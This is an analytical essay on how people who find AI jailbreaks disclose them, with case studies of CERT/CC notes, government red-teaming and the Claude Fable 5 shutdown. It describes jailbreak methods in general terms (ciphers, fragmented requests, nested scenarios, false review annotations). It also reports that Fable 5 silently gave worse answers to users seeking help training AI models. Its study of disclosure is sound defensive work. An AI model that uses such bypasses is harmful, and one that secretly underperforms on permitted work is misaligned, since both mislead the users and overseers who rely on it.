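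Another argument for posting is that it lets other people check claims about the jailbreak and its repair. After a private report, the company alone judges whether the jailbreak worked, how serious it was and whether the repair holds. Shen and colleagues could measure OpenAI's progress in 2023 only because people had posted jailbreak prompts. Businesses that build products on a model also benefit from knowing that its safeguards fail, and they don't learn this from a private report to the company.

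This is a good argument for showing the method to someone independent, but not necessarily to everyone. Someone who finds a jailbreak can give the method to a university group or a coordinator and publish only the results. Fire and colleagues did something similar when they announced the jailbreak in their paper without giving enough detail to copy it. Posting a screenshot with the prompt cropped out has the drawbacks of both approaches, because readers can't check it and the company may not be able to reproduce it.

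Posting a jailbreak does little to fix a model that people can download. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025 and opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in them. Pliny announced a jailbreak on X on 6 August instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). Neither the post nor a private report could have fixed the copies people already had. The post warned anyone who was about to rely on gpt-oss, though a private report might have helped OpenAI train its next model.

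### The case for reporting privately

The case for private reporting is strongest when a company can't fix a jailbreak quickly. Once the method is online, attackers can use it for the weeks or months the fix takes, and the finder can't take it back. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several findings that would have been risky to post. Testers from the two government institutes attacked successive versions of the company's classifiers before and after release.

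| What the testers found | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|
| False annotations, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the text, got past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them | Restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved its detection of disguised content |
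| Universal jailbreaks broke harmful text into pieces that looked harmless | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| An automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the finding to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

The encoded jailbreak is the clearest example. Anthropic could have blocked that one exploit but chose to redesign the system, which presumably took much longer. If the testers had posted their method on the first day, Anthropic would have been under pressure to block the exploit first, and attackers could have worked on variations of the method during the redesign.

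If Anthropic's account is accurate, these findings and repairs show that private reports can lead to thorough fixes, but Anthropic gives no dates, so they can't show that private reports lead to quick ones. Anthropic also helped the testers a great deal by giving them unprotected versions of its models, documents on how the safeguards worked, and live classifier scores, and by staying in daily contact during critical phases.

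Four private firms began testing the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had mitigated all their findings before it launched the model on 9 July, so none of those repairs took more than 36 days. The launch date was also a deadline, which OpenAI had its own reasons to meet.

AISI's results on the same model were less reassuring. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, apparently without weakening its hacking ability. An ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer, because AISI could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and the labels its classifiers gave.

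OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. If AISI had posted the originals, attackers would have had good starting points for finding variants that OpenAI's fixes might not have covered. This is a strong reason to keep the details private even after a company has patched the reported jailbreak.

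The case for keeping the existence of the jailbreaks private is weaker. People who use or regulate GPT-5.6 had reason to know that government testers kept breaking its safeguards, and they know because OpenAI published it in a few sentences of the system card. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog listed no post about these jailbreaks, although it listed several on other models. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on reporting security flaws, notes that the wider community of American defenders had no such early access to the model. Without those sentences in the system card, outsiders would have had no reason to ask whether the repairs worked.

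Companies also grant this kind of access voluntarily and can end it when they choose, even if it has helped fix many jailbreaks. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not let AISI test new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

The evidence on private reports comes mostly from invited testers and outsiders. Invited testers have a named contact, an agreed definition of a jailbreak and often a launch date to work towards, and companies like to publish how well this went. Outsiders write to a general address, and those who get no answer are the most likely to complain in public. The published cases therefore probably overstate how well private reporting works for invited testers and how badly it works for outsiders. But the gap seems real, and someone without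 a contact will probably get a slower response.

According to its system card, OpenAI is less worried about jailbreaks that work on a single cyber task, because serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges and an attacker would need a new jailbreak for each. The company first checks whether an attack works on several examples, then tries the successful ones on longer tasks. A report showing that a jailbreak works on more than one kind of request will therefore probably get attention sooner.

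### Going through CERT/CC

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help someone who has found a jailbreak and whom the company has ignored. In November 2024, Dave Kuszmar discovered a ChatGPT jailbreak called "Time Bandit", which confused the chatbot about which period of history the conversation was set in. SC Media, relying on BleepingComputer's account, says he went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. According to heise online, which draws on the same account, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a website for vulnerability reports. He also approached US government bodies.

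CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) gives 16 December 2024 as the date CERT/CC notified OpenAI, between two and seven weeks after Kuszmar's discovery. CERT/CC published the note on 30 January 2025, after its usual 45-day wait.

CERT/CC had also tried the jailbreak. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the test prompt and warned that it violated OpenAI's policies, but answered it anyway. One safeguard had apparently flagged the prompt without stopping the answer. The direct version of the jailbreak worked without logging in, so closing accounts would have done little to stop it. These details are much more useful to a company than a screenshot, and they come from an organisation with no stake in the claim.

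The note states that OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak and quotes a spokesperson thanking the finder. It doesn't give the date of the fix or any retest results. If OpenAI had fixed the jailbreak by the time CERT/CC published, the fix took at most 45 days from the notification, but by then Kuszmar had known about the jailbreak for two to three months. OpenAI may have acted because publication was approaching, or because the report had finally reached someone who understood it.

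CERT/CC's second case, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), involved many more companies. The first jailbreak, "Inception", was another of Kuszmar's findings and nests one imaginary scenario inside another. It worked with almost identical wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. The second, from Jacob Liddle, worked on seven of them.

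| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Dated reply in the note | Days from notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Time Bandit) | 16 December 2024 | None | 45 |
| DeepSeek (Inception) | 6 March 2025 | 27 March 2025 | 50 |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Inception) | 6 March 2025 | None | 50 |
| Meta (Inception) | 18 March 2025 | None | 38 |
| X (Inception) | 8 April 2025 | None | 17 |

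CERT/CC published the Inception note on 25 April 2025, and the dates in it apply to both jailbreaks. The companies were notified on different dates but shared one publication date, so X had about a third as long as Google to respond before publication. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of companies that CERT/CC notified.

DeepSeek took three weeks to reply. It argued that the model had made up the supposed internal information in the example, and that the finding was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. It promised to keep improving its general protection. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected", even though the company had accepted that the method was a jailbreak.

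For the other companies, the note includes no statement and lists their status as "unknown". Yet it also says that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreak. Both could be true if the companies wrote to CERT/CC outside the usual form, but a reader can't tell which ones acted or when. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own and was more concerned that the same words worked on so many systems. That assessment may explain the sparse replies better than indifference does.

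In both cases, CERT/CC delivered the report to a company and set a date for public disclosure, but it did not establish that the fix held. A finder who uses a coordinator still has reason to keep reworded versions of the jailbreak and test them after publication, because the published note describes the method in general terms and gives other people a starting point.

### Selling it or keeping it

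A bounty programme can help researchers find someone to read their report sooner, though most companies' own programmes exclude jailbreaks. 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024, accepts them and publishes some later. One entry from 0DIN (2025) covers a low-severity jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Grok 2. Its listed disclosure date is 19 March 2025, but 0DIN published it on 14 November, 240 days later. The delay was much longer than CERT/CC allowed, and it gave the companies more time to fix the problem but gave outsiders no way to check the fixes.

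A researcher reported jailbreaks of ChatGPT-4o through the 0DIN bounty program. SecurityWeek later tested them, couldn't reproduce them, and inferred that OpenAI had patched them. That inference is reasonable for the jailbreaks' published wording, but the tests don't show when OpenAI made the change, so the case is only weak evidence that bounties lead to quick fixes.

Someone who finds a jailbreak and tells no one keeps it from people who might misuse it, but also from the company that could fix it. On 24 July 2026, Pliny decided to withhold a universal jailbreak that he claimed to have found. No company or outside tester appears to have confirmed the claim since, and there is no public sign of a fix. If a jailbreak is powerful and has no quick fix, withholding it from the public would be the responsible choice, even for someone who usually posts them. Withholding it does more good if the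 company is told about the method privately, and it's unclear whether that happened.

It also leaves followers with only his word. A finder in that position can publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short string calculated from the text that reveals nothing useful about it. If the finder later releases the prompt, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. The hash doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked, so the finder also needs a trusted person to run it, preferably on the same day.

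### Choosing a deadline

For most serious jailbreaks, a private report with a deadline for publication seems the best choice for someone without a contact at the company. It gives the company a chance to act before attackers have the method, and a reason not to ignore the report. But if the deadline passes and the jailbreak still works, the finder must either publish it, which hurts the public, or back down.

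The finder can promise to publish the facts about a jailbreak on a set deadline, but not the prompt. Those facts would include which models were affected, when the company received the report, how it replied and how often the jailbreak still succeeds. The company would still suffer most of the embarrassment that publishing the prompt would cause, while attackers would learn little beyond the fact that a method exists. Even that helps attackers somewhat, so for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, it would be wiser to leave out the general approach as well.

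The length of the deadline should depend on the repair. By Anthropic's repair-time estimates, 45 days is generous for retraining a classifier but may be too short for a redesign like the one that followed the institutes' encoded jailbreak. A finder could start with 45 days and extend the deadline if the company explains what it is doing. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, shortening the deadline carries less risk, though the warning still shouldn't include the prompt.

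Posting a jailbreak immediately makes most sense when the content it produces is nearly harmless, or when the method is already widely available and the company has ignored a report about it. It's still worth sending the company the exact wording, the model version, the date, the number of attempts, and the success rate with and without the jailbreak. Staff who have to reconstruct these details from a viral post will take longer to start on a fix.

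### What Longpre and colleagues proposed

Much of this effort falls on the finder because AI companies have no common system for receiving reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues from computer security, machine learning, law and policy, describes how to build one. Its proposals cover AI flaws in general, and it cites jailbreaks that work on several companies' models as a reason for urgency.

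They want finders to use standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules while testing, so that companies can reproduce and triage findings more easily. A shared form for Inception, for instance, could have shown every company which wording worked on which version of its model. The FLARE-AI tool comes closest to this, but no leading company appears to have said that it will treat a FLARE-AI report as a formal submission.

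Longpre and colleagues also want companies to run broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks partly meets these criteria, but most of its competitors still have no comparable programme.

Companies' promises may not settle the legal question either. In the United States, safe harbours depend on what courts count as authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. *Policy Pulse* describes a pending appeal between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, in which judges must decide whether an AI agent may use a customer's account with the customer's consent after Amazon has forbidden it. The ruling could affect researchers who use AI agents to test other systems. In Britain, the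 changes researchers want to the Computer Misuse Act have stalled, and the defence under discussion would not cover people who hunt for bug bounties.

The last proposal is shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone it may affect. CERT/CC already does this for some jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information under their 2025 agreement, but neither gives an ordinary finder a reliable way to reach every affected company. The US Treasury also had until early July 2026 to form a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, but it is meant to coordinate fixes for software flaws in critical infrastructure. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne warned that the clearinghouse might function "like a committee" and stall after collecting information.

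Even good coordination won't make companies agree on what needs fixing. In July 2026 the security firm Wiz published details of a flaw in six AI coding assistants that let a malicious project trick users into approving changes to files outside the project. This was a software flaw, not a jailbreak, but the companies' responses varied as widely as they do for jailbreaks. Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed it by publication, while Augment and Windsurf were still working on it. Anthropic denied that it was a vulnerability, although it had added a relevant warning to Claude Code nine days before receiving Wiz's report.

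## The Claude Fable 5 case: a viral claim, a private report and one fix

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had jailbroken it, and researchers at Amazon privately reported a different way past its safeguards. Anthropic rejected Pliny's claim and announced no repair. It built a new classifier to stop Amazon's method, but the US government forced it to take the model offline before it released the classifier.

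Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards are supposed to keep that ability from the public, so bypassing them could matter much more than jailbreaking a weaker model.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
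| About 10 June | Pliny claims on X to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| By about 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about its researchers' method |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US government |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
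| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with the new classifier |

### Pliny's claim

According to SecurityWeek, Pliny said he used several AI agents together to get useful answers from Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt.

Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models but doesn't switch off the classifiers.

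The point about the classifiers is sound. The other model that answered may have been Claude Opus 4.8, which handles the requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. But Anthropic also defined a true jailbreak narrowly, as one that bypasses its core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Refusal training is a safeguard too, and a person who talks a model out of a refusal has jailbroken it in the ordinary sense, even if the answer is harmless.

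Neither side published enough for outsiders to settle the matter. Pliny's post may not have made a jailbreak public, since nobody can repeat an attack from screenshots. Anthropic said a review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce dangerous content. It requires Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days, so it had records to search, but no outsider appears to have checked the review. However, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the restriction on cyberattacks as already broken.

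There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed its safeguards because of Pliny's post. Anthropic doesn't mention him in its account of the June events, and the only repair it describes is the classifier aimed at Amazon's method. It later rewrote its biology classifier to let more harmless questions through. Anthropic could still have blocked Pliny's method without announcing it, since nobody appears to have published tests of the method from before and after the model's return. Anthropic and the reporters who spoke to people on both sides trace the shutdown to Amazon's report, although 0DIN blamed Pliny's post.

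Publicity did change something else about Fable 5 that week. At launch, Anthropic silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced AI models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that researchers objected, and late on 10 June Anthropic announced that it would openly switch those users to Opus 4.8 instead. The company could therefore respond to a public outcry in less than two days, at least when the remedy was to tell users what it was doing, but blocking a jailbreak is harder and tends to annoy users.

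### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the researchers' report and described their method in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). She wrote that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked for repairs to the code, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

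Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, did not mention this and described the findings as a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from the jailbreak in the cases Amazon reported. The jailbreak would then rate CJS-0 on the severity scale Anthropic published in July.

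Moussouris went further and argued that the researchers hadn't bypassed a guardrail. People who defend software need a model that can fix bugs, explain why the fix matters and test it. In her view, a company couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing code. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic had shared the report with her but wasn't paying her. Her assessment is the most detailed from anyone outside the companies and the government, although Anthropic chose to consult her.

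CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". Moussouris wrote that the signers believed the ban was wrong "whatever the paper says", which suggests some of them hadn't read the report. The letter is therefore weak evidence about how serious this jailbreak was, though it is good evidence that defenders valued the model.

The administration was more worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

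The comparison with weaker models only partly answers this. It shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not whether the same method could get Fable 5 to reveal a serious flaw that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither it nor Amazon appears to have published a test on code with such a flaw. The researchers' manual steps after the first answer also make it harder to tell how much of the result came from the model.

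Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is some evidence against the claim that Anthropic had released the model recklessly. But Anthropic reported this in a post it published as it settled the dispute, and the post doesn't include CAISI's data.

### The hours before the directive

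Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion invested. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On Thursday, 11 June, Jassy mentioned the findings during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was also worried about other companies' most advanced models.

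Sources told Axios that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). It's unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

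The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. The administration's account below comes from Sacks and an unnamed official, and Anthropic's comes from its statement and unnamed people close to the company.

| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| When did the government raise the problem? | Officials spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday | The government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, having given no earlier sign that it saw a national security threat |
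| What did it ask for? | That Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | That Anthropic take both models down within 90 minutes |
| What did it explain? | A trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails | It gave no details of the threat in the call, and only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak |
| What did Anthropic do? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused | Amodei and others argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same |

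Parts of both accounts could be true. Officials may have spent the morning discussing the jailbreak without calling it a national security threat until the afternoon. Amodei may also have disputed the need for a repair, and officials could have taken that as a refusal. But the 1 p.m. call is unlikely to have been unexpected if it followed hours of talks about withdrawing the model. A dated record of the calls would help settle this, but neither side appears to have published one.

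The deadline matters for judging Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. If Anthropic had only 90 minutes, withdrawal was the only realistic way to comply, because deploying a new classifier can take it days. If the talks began early in the morning, it had more time, though probably not enough to release a well-tested fix. It could have paused access while it worked on one. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that doing so would have prevented the whole affair. Anthropic's statement that night disputed the need for a recall and didn't mention any offer to fix the jailbreak.

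Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. His last successful request was at 9:57 p.m., and the next one failed at 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

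The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner publicly questioned whether the order was really about national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

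Semafor reported another possible reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access. Nolan and Tom's Hardware differ on the details, with one saying the suspected group used Amazon's jailbreak and the other saying it reached Mythos itself. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and no public evidence supports either account.

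Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns first. Jassy's call could still have prompted officials to make their own evaluation.

### What the new classifier does

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that any information the model gives in the rest isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It hasn't published how many attempts it tested or a separate result for reworded versions. An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even at a 1% rate, so the fix's effectiveness depends heavily on whether those answers are as harmless as Anthropic says.

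Outside tests don't settle this either. CAISI's results aren't public, and in July FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, so its tests provide little evidence about whether a narrow one still works.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. People had complained about Fable 5's restrictions even before the shutdown, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. After the model returned, Moussouris criticised its "trigger-happy guardrails" for stopping defenders from finding bugs and wasting computing power. Anthropic hasn't said how much the false positive rate rose, so outsiders can't weigh the extra blocked requests against the benefit.

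The classifier may bring little benefit for the flaws that Amazon reported. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, could identify the same flaws, so a user may get much the same answer. The classifier would be more useful if the method also worked on harder code, where Fable 5 has an advantage, but nobody has publicly shown whether it does.

### How long the fix took

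The time to fix depends on whether withdrawing the model counts as a fix. Under a broad definition it does, because taking Fable 5 offline stopped the jailbreak, but Anthropic didn't repair the safeguards until later. The table gives times in calendar days.

| Clock starts at | Until Anthropic withdrew the model (12 June) | Until it returned with the new classifier (1 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Release (9 June) | 3 days | 22 days |
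| Amazon's report to Anthropic (probably 9 to 11 June) | 1 to 3 days | 20 to 22 days |
| Jassy's report to the government (11 June) | 1 day | 20 days |
| The government's demand and Anthropic's public description of the method (12 June) | Less than 1 day | 19 days |

Attackers could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 for at most about three days, but Anthropic took about three weeks after hearing from Amazon to return with a fix. A company or its critics could accurately cite whichever figure suited them.

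The date of Pliny's claim is known, but not when his method stopped working, if it did. A tester could count the 12 June shutdown as a fix for whatever he had found only if someone confirmed that his method failed after 1 July.

The technical work probably took less than the full three weeks. Anthropic must have finished a version of the classifier before 30 June, because CAISI had tested it by then, but the company hasn't published the date. It says it can often adjust its weapons classifiers within 1 to 10 days. Some of the June delay was political. Senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and set out how to judge future jailbreaks.

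Press descriptions of the episode are too imprecise for measuring the delay. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks, and ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* gives three.

The shutdown also makes this repair hard to compare with others. Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry because its newest model was offline. But the public could not misuse Fable 5 during that time, so Anthropic could test the fix for longer than if people had still been using the jailbreak. It also needed the government's agreement before putting the repaired model back online.

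### Why Amazon's method got a fix

Anthropic considered both findings minor, so its view of their severity doesn't explain why it announced a fix for only one. Amazon's report was easier to act on because it described steps Anthropic could repeat and identified a particular kind of request that the classifiers were letting through. Pliny's screenshots showed answers that Anthropic said its classifiers had no reason to stop. Anthropic might therefore have treated the two findings differently even without outside attention.

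Still, government pressure was probably the deciding factor in Anthropic's fix. On 12 June, Anthropic argued that defenders used the behaviour in Amazon's report every day. By 30 June, it had trained a classifier to block that behaviour, accepting more false positives as a result. Sacks had meanwhile said publicly that the administration wanted to lift the restrictions once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Anthropic had also filed to go public, which made a long suspension especially costly.

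The classifier may not have been enough to get the controls lifted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", ITPro reports. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about significant jailbreaks. During the standoff, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, in a passage Willison quotes, that the solution might simply be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

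The effect of publicity is harder to separate from this pressure. The government acted before the public knew about Amazon's private finding, so a viral post can't explain the shutdown. After news coverage on 12 June made the finding widely known, Anthropic had to satisfy customers and investors as well as officials. That attention may have affected how quickly Anthropic finished the classifier or how broadly it set the block, but there is no public record of those decisions.

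The case is also weak evidence of how Anthropic treats private reports from ordinary researchers. Unlike most of them, Amazon has billions of dollars invested in the company and a chief executive who can call the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic had known about Amazon's finding for at most three days when the government stepped in, which is too short a time to tell whether it would have fixed the jailbreak voluntarily.

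## Telling whether publicity caused the fix

The Fable 5 case is hard to interpret because the government stepped in, but even without that, a fix that follows a viral post may not have been caused by it. If a jailbreak goes viral on a Monday and stops working that Thursday, the company may have responded to the publicity, but its staff may instead have found the jailbreak in their own records a week earlier, or a new version of the model may have been due that Thursday anyway. When OpenAI moved developers to a newer GPT-3.5 in February 2024, jailbreaks that had been public for more than eight months largely stopped working on the same day.

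Severity can also make publicity appear to speed up fixes when it has no effect. People are more likely to share a jailbreak that unlocks a lot, and the company has good reason to fix that one sooner. In a hypothetical example, people find 100 severe jailbreaks and 100 mild ones in the model of a company that ignores social media, and 60 of the severe ones and 20 of the mild ones go viral. If the company fixes 80% of the severe ones and 30% of the mild ones within a week, viral or not, it fixes 54 of the 80 viral jailbreaks in that time (68%) but only 56 of the other 120 (47%).

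A jailbreak's ease of use can also make publicity look like the cause of a fix. A prompt that anyone can paste in is easy to share and easy for a company to block.

Even if a post caused the fix, embarrassment may not have been the reason. The company may have first learned of the jailbreak from the post. The post may also have spread the method to many more attackers, which makes the jailbreak more dangerous, and both of the industry's draft rating schemes take that into account. People who say that companies fix whatever embarrasses them are making a narrower claim, that a large audience makes a company act faster on a jailbreak it already knows about and attackers can already find.

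### What each explanation predicts

| What sets the order of fixes | When fixes come | Equally severe private reports | What the repair covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Soon after wide spread, however old the first report is | Wait longer | Mostly the posted wording |
| Severity | Soon after the company confirms the danger | Take about as long | The method, if it is dangerous; harmless viral jailbreaks stay open |
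| What the company already knew | Sometimes too soon after the post for work to have started then | Take about as long | Possibly the method, since staff had more time |
| The release schedule | On the day of an update, many at once | End on the same day | Whatever the new version happens to resist |
| Ease of repair | Quickly for simple tricks, whoever has seen them | Take about as long if they are as easy to fix | Often just the text |

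The comparison with private reports is the most useful, because the other signs have explanations besides publicity. For example, a company that blocks only the posted wording may have released its quickest repair first. But outsiders have the least information about private reports, and the 2023 figures on how long people shared popular prompts don't fill that gap.

### Microsoft's image tools

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and to a Telegram group whose members used Designer, Microsoft's AI image generator. According to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*, members of the group were already sharing ways to disguise names and sexual acts so that Designer's filters missed them before the Swift images went viral.

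Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, had also reported what he said was a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Designer partly relied on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Jones reports his finding to Microsoft, whose security staff close the case the same day and suggest that he tell OpenAI |
| 9 December | Jones reports it to OpenAI |
| 14 December | Jones posts an open letter saying that the method still works, then deletes it because Microsoft's legal department demands it |
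| Week of 22 January 2024 | The Swift images go viral |
| By 29 January | Microsoft strengthens Designer's filters |
| 14 February | Jones describes further problems in an internal Microsoft post |
| 6 March | Jones writes to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency |
| By 8 March | Microsoft blocks some of the requests he complained about |

Microsoft changed Designer within about a week of the images going viral, and up to 59 days after Jones's first report. This timing is consistent with publicity deciding what got fixed first. It is also consistent with political pressure, since SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the White House had responded to the images and called for more regulation.

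Microsoft's statements are more revealing than the dates. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* quotes the company as saying it couldn't reproduce the Swift images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its explicit-content filters. Microsoft strengthened the text filters anyway, "out of an abundance of caution".

Microsoft had said much the same about Jones's report. It told GeekWire that his techniques didn't get past the filters in any of its image products, and OpenAI said they didn't get past its safeguards either. Jones disagreed. Microsoft denied finding a bypass in both cases, but it announced stronger filters only after the case that made the news. Since it hadn't confirmed a flaw in Designer, it must have had another reason to act.

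The two cases weren't equally serious, though. The Swift images had a real victim, and people were already making more like them. A company that ranked problems by the harm they were doing could have put the images first even without press attention. Jones's report may also have been weaker than he believed, and no outsider appears to have tested his method before and after the January change.

The fix extended beyond Swift. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user complaining that the names of several other celebrities now produced only generic women. This is evidence against a purely cosmetic fix, but it comes from a few unhappy users, and we can infer little from it about other ways of disguising a request.

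The events of March allow a closer comparison. Jones told colleagues in an internal post on 14 February that Copilot Designer, another Microsoft tool running on DALL-E 3, made alarming pictures in response to an ordinary phrase about abortion. He said it also drew teenagers with assault rifles, a problem he had reported before. By his account, the post got more than 70,000 views within Microsoft. Three weeks later, he wrote to the board and the FTC. By 8 March the tool was refusing both requests, according to a CNBC report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Other problems remained, including violent pictures of car crashes.

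These were ordinary requests that the tool should have handled better, so nobody needed a jailbreak. But the person complaining, the product and the requests were all the same before and after 6 March, so a difference in severity can't explain why Microsoft acted when it did. Microsoft also blocked particular requests while leaving related problems open, as a company responding to press coverage would be expected to do. But the complaint reached the FTC and the public at almost the same time, so Microsoft may have worried more about the regulator than about the headlines.

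Jones's letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), suggests a more mundane reason why his private reports had no effect. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five employees. The office gave no tracking number, and Jones knew of no promised response time. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to the people running it. If that's right, publicity may have worked mainly by getting the complaint to someone who could act on it, and a better internal reporting system might have had the same effect. Microsoft disputes this account and describes its internal channels as robust.

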